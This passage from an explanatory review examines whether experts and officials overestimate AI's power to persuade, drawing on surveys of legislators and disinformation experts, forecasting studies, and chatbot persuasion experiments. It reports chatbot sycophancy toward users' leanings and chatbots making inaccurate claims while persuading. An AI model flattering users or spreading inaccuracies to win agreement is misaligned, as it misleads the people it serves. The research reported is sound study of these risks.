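Chen and Chiu also asked participants to tell AI-written messages from human-written ones. Participants were right 53.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their scores had a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points. Guessing every answer on a six-message test, the length used in the study's second stage, would give a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the first test was about as long, the differences between participants were probably mostly luck, and those who rated their AI literacy highly had little real advantage to be confident about. However, people can resist a message's influence without recognising that AI wrote it. For example, someone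 could dismiss the claim that lemon water prevents 90% of cancers while wrongly believing that a person wrote it.

In the second stage of the study, Chen and Chiu randomly assigned 378 people to a short lesson on how AI works and where it goes wrong, on fact-checking or on recognising emotional manipulation, or to a control group that read about travel. Compared with the control group, the gap narrowed by 0.38 points after the lesson on AI, 0.45 after the one on fact-checking and 0.52 after the one on manipulation. If knowledge of AI itself widened the gap, as the correlation might suggest, the lesson on AI should have widened it too. The correlation more likely arises because confident people rate both their literacy and their resistance highly. However, a fifteen-minute lesson may not have the same effect as a career in AI research.

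The case for a larger gap among experts is plausible but weak, because it relies on self-rated literacy, on false health messages rather than political argument, and on a correlation that conflicts with the study's own experiment.

### Legislators and journalists

Politicians' beliefs about persuasion matter more than most people's because politicians can turn their beliefs into law. Yet scholars have largely ignored how elites perceive the news media, according to *Public and Elite Perceptions of News Media in Politics*, an overview of the research. One exception is Dohle, Blank and Vowe's (2012) survey of the German parliament, *Wie sehen Parlamentarier den Einfluss der Medien?* (How do parliamentarians see the influence of the media?).

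In spring 2009, Dohle and colleagues asked all 612 members of the Bundestag how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that media reports strongly influenced their own picture of politics, that of their friends and acquaintances, and that of the general population. The 208 who replied gave averages of 2.37 for themselves, 3.78 for people they knew and 4.32 for the population. Dohle and colleagues call the gap of nearly two points between themselves and the population remarkably large. Each party's members gave the population an average between 4.21 and 4.36, and long-serving members answered much like newer ones.

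The gap among legislators is real, but it may well be justified. Members of the Bundestag see politics at work every day, while most voters know it mainly from the news, so media reports probably shape voters' picture of politics more. The question was also about people's picture of politics, which a report can change without changing their vote. The 4.32 is a level of agreement, and there is no measured effect to compare it with.

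An earlier study by Dohle and Vowe (2010) compared politicians with journalists and ordinary citizens. The politicians rated the media's influence on themselves lower than the other two groups did. The sample was not representative, and its politicians included party activists and some trade union officials. On a similar scale, the politicians rated the influence on themselves at 2.95 and the influence on the population at 4.44. Their rating for the population was similar to that of Bundestag members, but they rated the influence on themselves higher.

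Members of the Bundestag tended to agree that the media had too much influence (3.60 out of 5) but rejected limiting the media's influence on politics, for example through rules requiring more factual reporting (1.87). Dohle and colleagues estimated that members who rated the media's influence on the population one point higher favoured limits by 0.24 points more. They attributed about 0.15 points of this to members disapproving of the influence because they perceived it as strong, and favouring limits as a result. The remaining direct link was too weak to distinguish from chance. They add that the causation could run the other way, with members who distrust the media coming to believe that the media mislead voters.

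Politicians' beliefs about media influence can also affect their own behaviour. Cohen, Tsfati and Sheafer (2008), in *The influence of presumed media influence in politics*, surveyed 56 members of the Israeli parliament. They combined the answers with parliamentary records, data on how often each member appeared in the news, and rankings by 20 parliamentary reporters of how eager the members were for coverage. Members who believed more strongly in the power of the media put more effort into getting covered, and those who put in more effort tended to appear in the news more often and be more active in parliament. As Dohle and colleagues describe the results, the influence members presumed the media had on voters mattered, but the influence they presumed it had on their fellow members made no significant difference.

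Tsfati and Livio (2008) found that journalists, too, tend to think the media influence others more than themselves. In *Constructive or repressive?*, Bernhard and Dohle (2016) asked 960 German journalists only about the influence on others. The journalists' average rating of the internet's political influence on the German public was 3.29 on a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (very large influence). That is fairly moderate, even though the profession has a reputation for alarm. The survey measured presumed influence, not a self-other gap or the number of people affected.

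Journalists who thought the internet had more influence were slightly more likely to support restricting that influence (coefficient .11) and slightly more likely to use their own articles to contradict political views they disagreed with (.09). Few supported any restrictions, and average support was 1.81 out of 5.

Journalists who worked at least partly for online media rated the internet's influence higher than other journalists did. Bernhard and Dohle had predicted this, partly because believing the internet is influential makes such journalists' own work seem more important. The same motive could affect people who study or build AI. A researcher who has spent years on persuasive chatbots has a motive to believe that chatbots are persuasive, whether or not she thinks they would persuade her. If that motive inflated her estimate of their effect on the public, the third-person effect would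 not explain the error.

### Disinformation experts and the World Economic Forum

*On the same page?* (Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 92 people who work against disinformation in Europe: 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists. The researchers recruited them between January and May 2025, mainly through the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that the European Commission co-founded and consults about policy. These respondents are much closer to AI regulation than the German legislators of 2009.

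Respondents were broadly alarmed, but less so about the consequences that matter most for elections. Ninety per cent agreed that AI-generated disinformation would cause confusion about what is real and fake, and 45% agreed strongly. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that it would undermine democratic debate. Thirty-two per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that it would disrupt political decision-making, the highest share of neutral answers to any of the six statements about risk.

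Most of the same experts also agreed that AI-generated disinformation was part of the moral panics that surround new technologies, and only a quarter disagreed that it was a variation on long-standing problems. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that experts see these views as compatible with concern. An expert can think that AI makes an old problem somewhat worse and that newspapers exaggerate it.

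The journalists stood out on one statement, that people will stop believing anything they see. They gave it an average of 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.85 among academics and 4.62 among fact-checkers. The difference was statistically significant, although there were only 16 journalists. The statement is about general distrust rather than persuasion. In some respects this is the opposite danger, since a person who believes nothing she sees is difficult to persuade with a fake video.

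The survey cannot measure the self-other gap because the experts rated their own ability to deal with AI-generated disinformation but were not asked to rate the public's on the same scale. They rated themselves at 5.49 out of 7, higher than members of the public had rated themselves on similar scales in other studies, and fact-checkers rated themselves at 6.05. Even if they had also rated the public's ability, their confidence might be accurate, since fact-checkers detect false content for a living. Weikmann and colleagues point out that their survey measured perceived rather than actual competence.

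The answers about responsibility hint only faintly at how the experts see the public. Academics rated news users' responsibility for countering AI-generated disinformation at 4.74 out of 7, while fact-checkers rated it at 3.62. Academics may have more confidence in ordinary people's ability to protect themselves, or they may see people's lack of skill as the problem and want to teach them better. These two readings imply opposite estimates of how easily AI misleads the public.

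The most widely quoted expert ranking is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*. The Forum surveys people in business, government, universities and other organisations, and asks them to rate how severe various risks will be over the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first for the two-year period in the 2024 and 2025 reports, and second in the 2026 report, behind economic conflict between states.

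The misinformation category in these rankings covers misinformation from every source, and the adverse effects of AI are a separate item on the list. A respondent thinking of politicians' lies or state television would have contributed to the same ranking as one thinking of chatbots. Even so, people often cite the rankings as evidence about AI. Yan and colleagues, for example, describe the top risk in the 2024 report as AI-powered misinformation.

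A rank is harder to check against the actual size of a risk than a level of concern is. Misinformation could have dropped from first to second in 2026 because respondents thought it had become less dangerous, or because trade wars looked worse than before. What happened in the 2024 elections also cannot prove the ranking wrong, although Simon and Altay have since argued that AI affected them much less than many people had feared. Even if misinformation changed very few votes, it would still belong at the top of the list if every other risk was less severe.

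The respondents were also not chosen for their knowledge of persuasion. For most of them, an answer about misinformation is closer to an informed citizen's opinion than to a forecast by a researcher who runs persuasion experiments. Treating the ranking as the view of experts on AI persuasion therefore overstates its authority.

### Safety researchers' scenarios

AI safety researchers have usually explained their concern by describing what persuasive systems could do, and their arguments depend less on a low opinion of the public than one might expect. An influential early example is *Artificial Influence* by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, published in 2023, before most of the large experiments on chatbots and political opinion.

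Burtell and Woodside began with systems that already influenced what people bought, watched and clicked on, and noted that a system can persuade people even if nobody designed it to. They expected future systems to become more persuasive by seeming more human and forming continuing relationships with users. AI would also let whoever controlled it tailor persuasion to each person at a scale human persuaders could not match. They warned that if such systems became both highly persuasive and ubiquitous, they could change the information environment enough to contribute to humanity losing control of its future. They considered bans, requirements for AI systems to identify themselves, systems built to be truthful, and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be completely reliable.

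The third-person effect could distort one step of this argument, the judgement of how much more persuasive a humanlike, personalised system would be. A researcher who thinks the public gullible may accept that step too easily. The other steps concern cost, scale and the design of the systems, and they would be just as strong or weak if everyone were equally hard to persuade. The final warning is about a loss of control by people in general, including experts. It doesn't predict how many people would change their minds, or by when, so no result from current systems could show that it was too high. The experiments can still test parts of the argument, such as whether tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive.

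By 2025, safety researchers were stating the case more cautiously. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, covered the manipulation of public opinion. The panel wrote that AI could produce persuasive content cheaply and on a large scale, but that researchers had not agreed on how much effect its malicious use would have. In the 2026 edition, the panel concluded that AI-generated content could change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that malicious use in the real world was documented but not yet widespread.

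Experts whose view of the public had led them to exaggerate would probably not have answered this way. The claim about experiments concerns the effect per exposure, and researchers can check it. The claim about real-world use is modest and partly about reach. Neither is an estimate of the effect on a population, which is what people mean when they say the danger is exaggerated.

A panel's published conclusions are a poor measure of its members' private estimates, however. A report that many experts must agree on tends to leave out the most alarming and most dismissive opinions, so a member who privately expects AI to decide the next election could sign the same cautious paragraph as one who expects it to have no effect. Finding out whether safety researchers overrate AI persuasion requires asking each of them for a numerical estimate of how much a specific message will affect a specific audience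 by a specific date, before anyone knows the result.

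## How well forecasters predict persuasion and other treatment effects

Social scientists have collected numerical forecasts of the results of many experiments on political messages, health campaigns and development programmes, but rarely of experiments on persuasion by AI. Researchers can measure how far a forecast was from the actual result, which makes forecasts better evidence of distortion than expressions of worry.

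A forecaster can misjudge how large effects are on average, or which messages work best. Suppose that three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and that two people try to predict this:

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Priya's forecast | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Tom's forecast | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Priya ranks the messages perfectly but overestimates their average persuasiveness by a factor of three and a half. Tom ranks them backwards but gets the average right. Priya's forecasts are therefore more useful to a campaign choosing a message to broadcast, while Tom's are more useful to a government deciding whether such messages threaten elections. A single accuracy score can hide this difference. Priya's average squared error is 25 and Tom's is under 3, even though subtracting 5 points from each of her forecasts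 would make them all correct.

### Political professionals and the public

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a survey experiment with 67,215 observations, each pairing one respondent with one message. They then collected 22,763 predictions of these effects from 1,524 political practitioners and 63,442 from 21,247 laypeople. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

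Both groups did barely better than chance. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue also did poorly. Experience, expertise, sources of information and demographics explained little about who predicted well.

Some of this failure may come from noise in the results. The experiment had about 390 observations per message on average, so chance could easily move a message's measured effect by 0.05 SD. If the true effects of most messages were close together, even a perfect forecaster would seem to rank many of them wrongly. The average effect across all 172 messages is much less noisy, so the experiment is a better test of whether people overestimate how powerful messages are in general than of whether they can rank them.

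Broockman and colleagues report that laypeople overestimated the average size of effects, and that once the analysis allowed for this, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than laypeople. Any advantage the practitioners had therefore came mostly from a better idea of how large effects usually are. Their own expectations could still have been wrong, either too high by a smaller amount or too low.

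The best evidence on whether practitioners also overestimate effects comes from *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages encouraging mask-wearing would affect Republicans and Democrats, compared with a baseline message. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. The forecasts were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had no effect on them. Forecasters may have expected Democrats to be receptive and overlooked that many of them needed no persuading.

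Professionals therefore probably exaggerate the power of messages less than the public does. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that officials or safety researchers overestimate it by as much as laypeople do, for example in the practitioner study. But practitioners who write and test messages have learned from experience that most messages have little effect. An AI researcher or a regulator may never have seen the results of a persuasion experiment, and may be closer to laypeople in that respect.

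### Overestimating effects of every kind

People also overestimate the effects of many treatments other than messages. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers ask for forecasts of their results. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger.

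In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) pooled five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. They also systematically overestimated how well interventions worked.

These findings are compatible, because forecasts can be informative and still be further from the truth than a guess of zero. Suppose two programmes have effects of 0.02 and 0.04 SD and a forecaster predicts 0.10 and 0.20. She is right that the second effect is twice the first, but her errors are 0.08 and 0.16, while someone who predicted zero both times would be off by only 0.02 and 0.04. Dividing her forecasts by five would make them perfect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts like this and giving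 more weight to people who have been accurate before. Averaging different people's forecasts also helps, because their random errors tend to cancel out.

Forecasters can overestimate treatment effects without a third-person effect. Bowen's behavioural scientists also overestimated how often published psychology findings would replicate, and this error has little to do with thinking other people gullible. They seem to have been overconfident in their own field. A scientist who expects a reminder letter to get many more people to save for retirement may well expect it to work on her too.

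Careless answers can also make forecasts too high. If the true effect is close to zero and hardly anyone considers that a treatment might backfire, most errors will be overestimates because there is little room to guess below the right answer. This could explain some of the inflation in forecasts by laypeople, who often don't know how large a typical effect is.

Familiarity with experimental results seems to improve forecasts more than knowledge of the subject does. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but that expertise in a project's field did not increase accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) found that 127 professional economists predicted the results of an education policy experiment far more accurately than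 a representative sample of 6,200 German households. Giving the households well-calibrated numbers as a starting point improved their predictions by about as much as a university-level education did. Much of the economists' advantage may therefore have come from knowing what such experiments usually find. This suggests that people who have read many persuasion experiments should forecast AI persuasion better than people who know only how the systems work, though nobody has compared these groups directly.

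### Forecasts after a failed pilot

*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people correct their optimism after seeing a treatment fail. The 280 forecasters were academics, graduate students and research staff, and the most accurate earned a modest bonus. In the trial, members of the provincial assembly of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, recorded phone messages for heads of households. Some messages ended with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The researchers measured whether the calls changed people's views of the politician and the government, and their willingness to hold the politician accountable.

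| | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the call on views of the politician | 0.09 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Effect on views of the government | 0.06 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Effect on accountability | 0.05 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Households that answered the phone | 48.9% | 73.1% |
| Of those asked after answering, share who answered the question | 50.9% | 23.8% |

The forecasters overestimated every effect of the call, often by a factor of five or more. They remained too optimistic even after learning that a smaller pilot of the same programme had found no significant effects. They may have been less stubborn than this suggests, because the pilot's estimates for the call, though too imprecise to rule out zero, averaged about 0.05 SD, not far below the average forecast of 0.07 SD. A careful forecaster would not have lowered her estimate to zero just because the pilot's results were not significant.

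Ahrenshop and colleagues go too far in arguing that, without special knowledge, the right forecast for a trial is zero because so many trials find nothing. In their count, close to half of the trials in one leading political science journal and about a third in two others had null results. But if half of all programmes do nothing and the other half have an effect of 0.13 SD, the best average forecast is 0.065 SD, almost exactly what these experts predicted. One disappointing trial cannot show that 280 people are biased, because they all forecast the same result. The average over DellaVigna and Vivalt's 66 projects is better evidence of a general bias.

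The errors about reach are more relevant to AI persuasion. Forecasters underestimated how many people would answer the phone and overestimated how many of them would answer the question, by roughly 25 points each. These errors partly cancelled. Multiplying the two forecasts implies that about 25% of households would do both, and about 17% did. Someone who estimated only the final figure would therefore have seemed fairly well informed.

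Prompting forecasters to think about reach didn't significantly change their predictions of effects either. Ahrenshop and colleagues asked a random half of them to predict how many people would answer before they predicted the effects, expecting this to remind them that many households would never hear the message. Experts asked about AI and elections may likewise fail to lower their estimates to account for the people a chatbot never reaches, unless the question makes them multiply the effect on people reached by the share reached.

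Seeing the pilot's results changed the forecasts of self-declared experts least. Among forecasters unfamiliar with research on information technology in government, those who had seen the results predicted that 40% of people would answer the question, compared with 56% among those who had not. Forecasters who called themselves familiar with this research predicted 53% whether or not they had seen the results. The true figure was 24%, so the unfamiliar forecasters who had seen the results came closest. However, the results shown covered attitudes rather than response rates, so it was reasonable for the experts not to change this forecast.

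### When people expect too little

People do not always overestimate persuasion. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked 795 Americans to predict how news articles about climate change would affect readers who were sceptical, moderate or already concerned. The researchers had selected 60 articles that earlier participants considered most likely to persuade sceptics. Even so, concerned forecasters expected essentially no change among sceptics, and sceptical forecasters expected the articles to make other sceptics more opposed.

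Tohidi and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,000 sceptics to read one of the 60 articles or an unrelated one. The climate articles increased belief that climate change is urgent by 0.23 SD. They had no significant overall effect on support for climate policies, intentions to act or donations, and an index of all four outcomes rose by only 0.07 SD. So forecasters who expected no change were wrong about sceptics' beliefs but roughly right about what they would support or do. An estimate of AI persuasion can go wrong in the same way if the forecaster is thinking of votes and the experiment measures agreement with a statement.

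By contrast, people expected the articles to have large effects on readers who were moderate or already concerned. Tohidi and colleagues did not test these predictions, and the forecasts cannot be compared directly with the experiment's results because the researchers standardised the forecasts by their spread. People clearly got the direction of the effect on sceptics wrong, but it's unclear whether they overestimated the effects on everyone else.

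Sceptics made the least accurate forecasts, even though they might have been expected to understand other sceptics best. They apparently overestimated how rigid people who shared their view were. If experts see their political opponents as immovable and undecided voters as easily led, they could underestimate AI's effect on opponents and overestimate its effect on undecided voters. A single estimate for "the public" would not reveal either mistake.

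### Forecasts about AI

Research on chatbots that flatter their users provides one scored forecast of AI's influence on people. Critics worry that this flattery, known as sycophancy, pushes people towards more extreme versions of what they already wanted to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give to someone else. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

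The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict how the conversations would affect people's choices, and 82.3% expected them to push people with opposite leanings further apart. The conversations instead brought their choices closer together by 0.22 SD. Only 10.0% of the researchers had predicted that choices would converge by at least that much. Senior researchers were about as likely as junior ones to predict divergence, and computer scientists about as likely as economists.

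The experts clearly expected more harm from AI than the experiment found, but they did not necessarily overestimate how much AI influences people. The conversations had a considerable influence, but they brought people's choices closer together, which most experts did not expect. The experts were right that sycophancy pushes choices apart, since a version of the chatbot instructed to flatter more brought them together by less. Even that version did not drive people further apart than having no conversation.

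Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, allow for it and still learn from the rest of the advice. An expert who allows for flattery herself but assumes that ordinary users don't would be showing a third-person effect. Experts might instead have read that chatbots are sycophantic, as this one was, and overlooked how much useful information they also provide. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask the experts how the same conversation would change their own decisions. The experiment was about personal advice, and a chatbot that argues for a candidate might affect people differently.

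Nobody appears to have published experts' forecasts of how far a chatbot would move political opinions and then scored them against an experiment. In a related exercise in late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI developments for the coming year, including whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. Their median forecast was a 40% chance that it would, but this could not be scored because the rating no longer existed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of the forecasters as fairly junior, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

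OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the organisers could not score the answer. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) explains that the company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. A score would have shown only whether people could predict OpenAI's rating, which depends on its tests and thresholds as well as on how persuasive its models are. A single outcome also cannot prove a 40% forecast wrong.

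The same group's other forecasts do not show a general habit of exaggerating AI. Their median forecasts were close to the actual scores on tests of machine-learning research and difficult mathematics, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI-risk researcher who took part, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

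Forecasters in an older tournament clearly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast developments related to threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 questions that had results by 2025. On the four questions about how soon AI would reach particular scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters only 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then.

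These results make it less likely that experts overestimate AI persuasion simply because they overestimate AI in general. If more capable models are also more persuasive, people who underestimated progress in 2022 may also have underestimated how persuasive chatbots would become. However, persuasion depends on how people respond as well as on the system, unlike a test score. Participants in the same tournament were much too optimistic about climate technology, where success depended on costs and construction as well as on inventions. For example, they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air by 2024. Participants' accuracy on the questions with results was also unrelated to how high a risk they assigned to human extinction or other catastrophes, so a good record on AI benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's view of the larger danger.

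In experiments on national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots that argued for a candidate moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the experiments, as saying this was "a shockingly large effect to me". So at least one expert who knew the research on persuasion well seems to have underestimated the effect per exposure.

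Velez and colleagues, by contrast, overestimated reach. They expected nearly every participant in the stealth group to encounter at least one of the chatbot's arguments about universal basic income, but only a third had done so after five weeks. The share rose to 60% by the end, after the researchers changed the platform to encourage more conversations about economics. They had chosen the topic because they expected it to come up easily, and had tested their instructions on real conversations beforehand.

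If such errors are common, they could cancel out. An expert who expects half the true effect per exposure and twice the true reach will still predict the effect on an election correctly. But two remarks are not enough to establish a pattern, especially since researchers are more likely to mention surprising results than expected ones.

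## Experiments on what one conversation with an AI does

A lasting shift in public opinion depends on how many people are exposed to persuasion, how much each exposure changes their views, and how long the change lasts. Researchers have measured the effect of each exposure most thoroughly. In recent survey experiments, tens of thousands of paid participants discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and on average they moved several points towards its position. Experts who predicted that chatbots could change minds in conversation were right, but the experiments give less support to some of their reasons, such as the power of arguments tailored to each person.

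### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. A participant first rates how much she agrees with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. She then talks with a randomly assigned chatbot, which either argues for the statement or discusses something unrelated to politics. After the conversation she rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings.

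Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuasion group ends at 58 and the neutral group at 48. The persuasion group rose by 13 points, but it would probably have risen by 3 anyway, as the neutral group did, perhaps because people answer a little differently when they see a question again. The effect is therefore 10 points.

Researchers often call these points "percentage points", although they are not percentages of people. An average shift of 10 could mean that every participant moved from 30 to 40 and still disagrees, or that one in five moved from 25 to 75 and now agrees. Other researchers report the change in the share of people who support a policy, which is closer to what a vote measures and can give a much larger number. In Velez and colleagues' study, the overt conversation moved people by about 12% of the scale but raised the share who supported the chatbot's side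 by 21 percentage points.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. Among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 15.2 points, probably because people who already agree have less room to move. An expert estimating how far a chatbot moves "people" could correctly give either number.

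With both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a written message alone produced about two-thirds of this effect. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the model added 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Points added to the effect |
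|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

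The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. One round of changes at this stage therefore changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. A forecaster who judged future persuasiveness only by model size could overestimate or underestimate it.

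Tailoring added the least. Burtell and Woodside had expected AI to become more persuasive partly by tailoring its arguments to each person, and many other warnings rely on the same idea. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded a point. But every chatbot in the study could respond to what a participant wrote, so even the "untailored" ones adapted to the participant during the conversation. The 0.4 points therefore measure only the advantage of knowing about the participant in advance.

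Facts seemed to matter much more. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and found that persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Instructing the AI to provide information worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the study's conditions.

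Information-based instructions don't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instructions in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, the instructions made no overall difference. They slightly increased the persuasive effects of models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Facts may still be what persuades people, since a model that already uses them well would gain little from being told to use them. But the drop for GPT-4.1 suggests that adding more facts can also make a model less persuasive.

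Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the AI claims in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. A typical conversation would then contain 22.5 claims, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in 5.6 (16%) in the average condition.

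The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how persuasive a chatbot that lied freely could be.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

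Opinions about a policy that people rarely think about are probably easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were much larger, at about 10 points. Perhaps Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump and Harris.

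These experiments had no neutral chat. Every participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, so a comparison between the groups combines the effects of two chatbots pulling in opposite directions. The results for the candidate people said they would vote for show how much this matters:

| Candidate | Difference between the two groups (pp) | Rise after talking with the candidate's own chatbot (pp) |
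|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The rest of each difference comes from voters the opposing chatbot drew away. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant estimate of what a campaign would gain from its own chatbot, though without a neutral group those figures may include some changes that would have happened anyway. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

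Facts again seemed to matter, at least for one candidate. When the researchers told the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, to avoid facts and evidence, his support rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.2. Relying on facts also carries a risk. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that chatbots can spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other, even when told to be truthful.

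The usual benchmark for the size of these effects is Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small…* (2020), which drew on 59 randomised experiments. Velez and colleagues describe a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale as comparable to the effect those experiments found on how favourably people saw a candidate. That would be a little over one point on a 100-point scale. By this rough conversion, the pro-Harris chatbot was about three times as persuasive as a typical advertisement, and the pro-Trump chatbot was only slightly more persuasive than one.

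Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with campaign videos more directly. In August 2025 they randomly assigned people to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, talk with a chatbot, or see nonpolitical content. On letting illegal immigrants pay the lower resident tuition at state colleges, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and the video had an effect of 5.9. The researchers took the 5.9 figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had left the minimum wage video blank.

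The earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which used an older model, found no significant difference between chatbots and human campaigners. All four newer models were more persuasive than the videos. In a second experiment in November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots arguing on both sides of each issue and found Anthropic's Claude the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. The median conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. Conversations of that length took about nine minutes in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. One and a half times the effect of an advertisement may be a poor use of nine minutes of a voter's attention if the voter would have watched several advertisements in that time.

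The subject of a message can also matter more than whether an advertisement or a chatbot delivers it. The video about tuition fees apparently changed far more minds than any of the chatbots did in the US presidential race. Estimates of how AI persuasion could affect an election should therefore start from experiments on candidates, because the larger effects were mostly found for policies on which few people have firm opinions.

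### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement commits a participant to nothing, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

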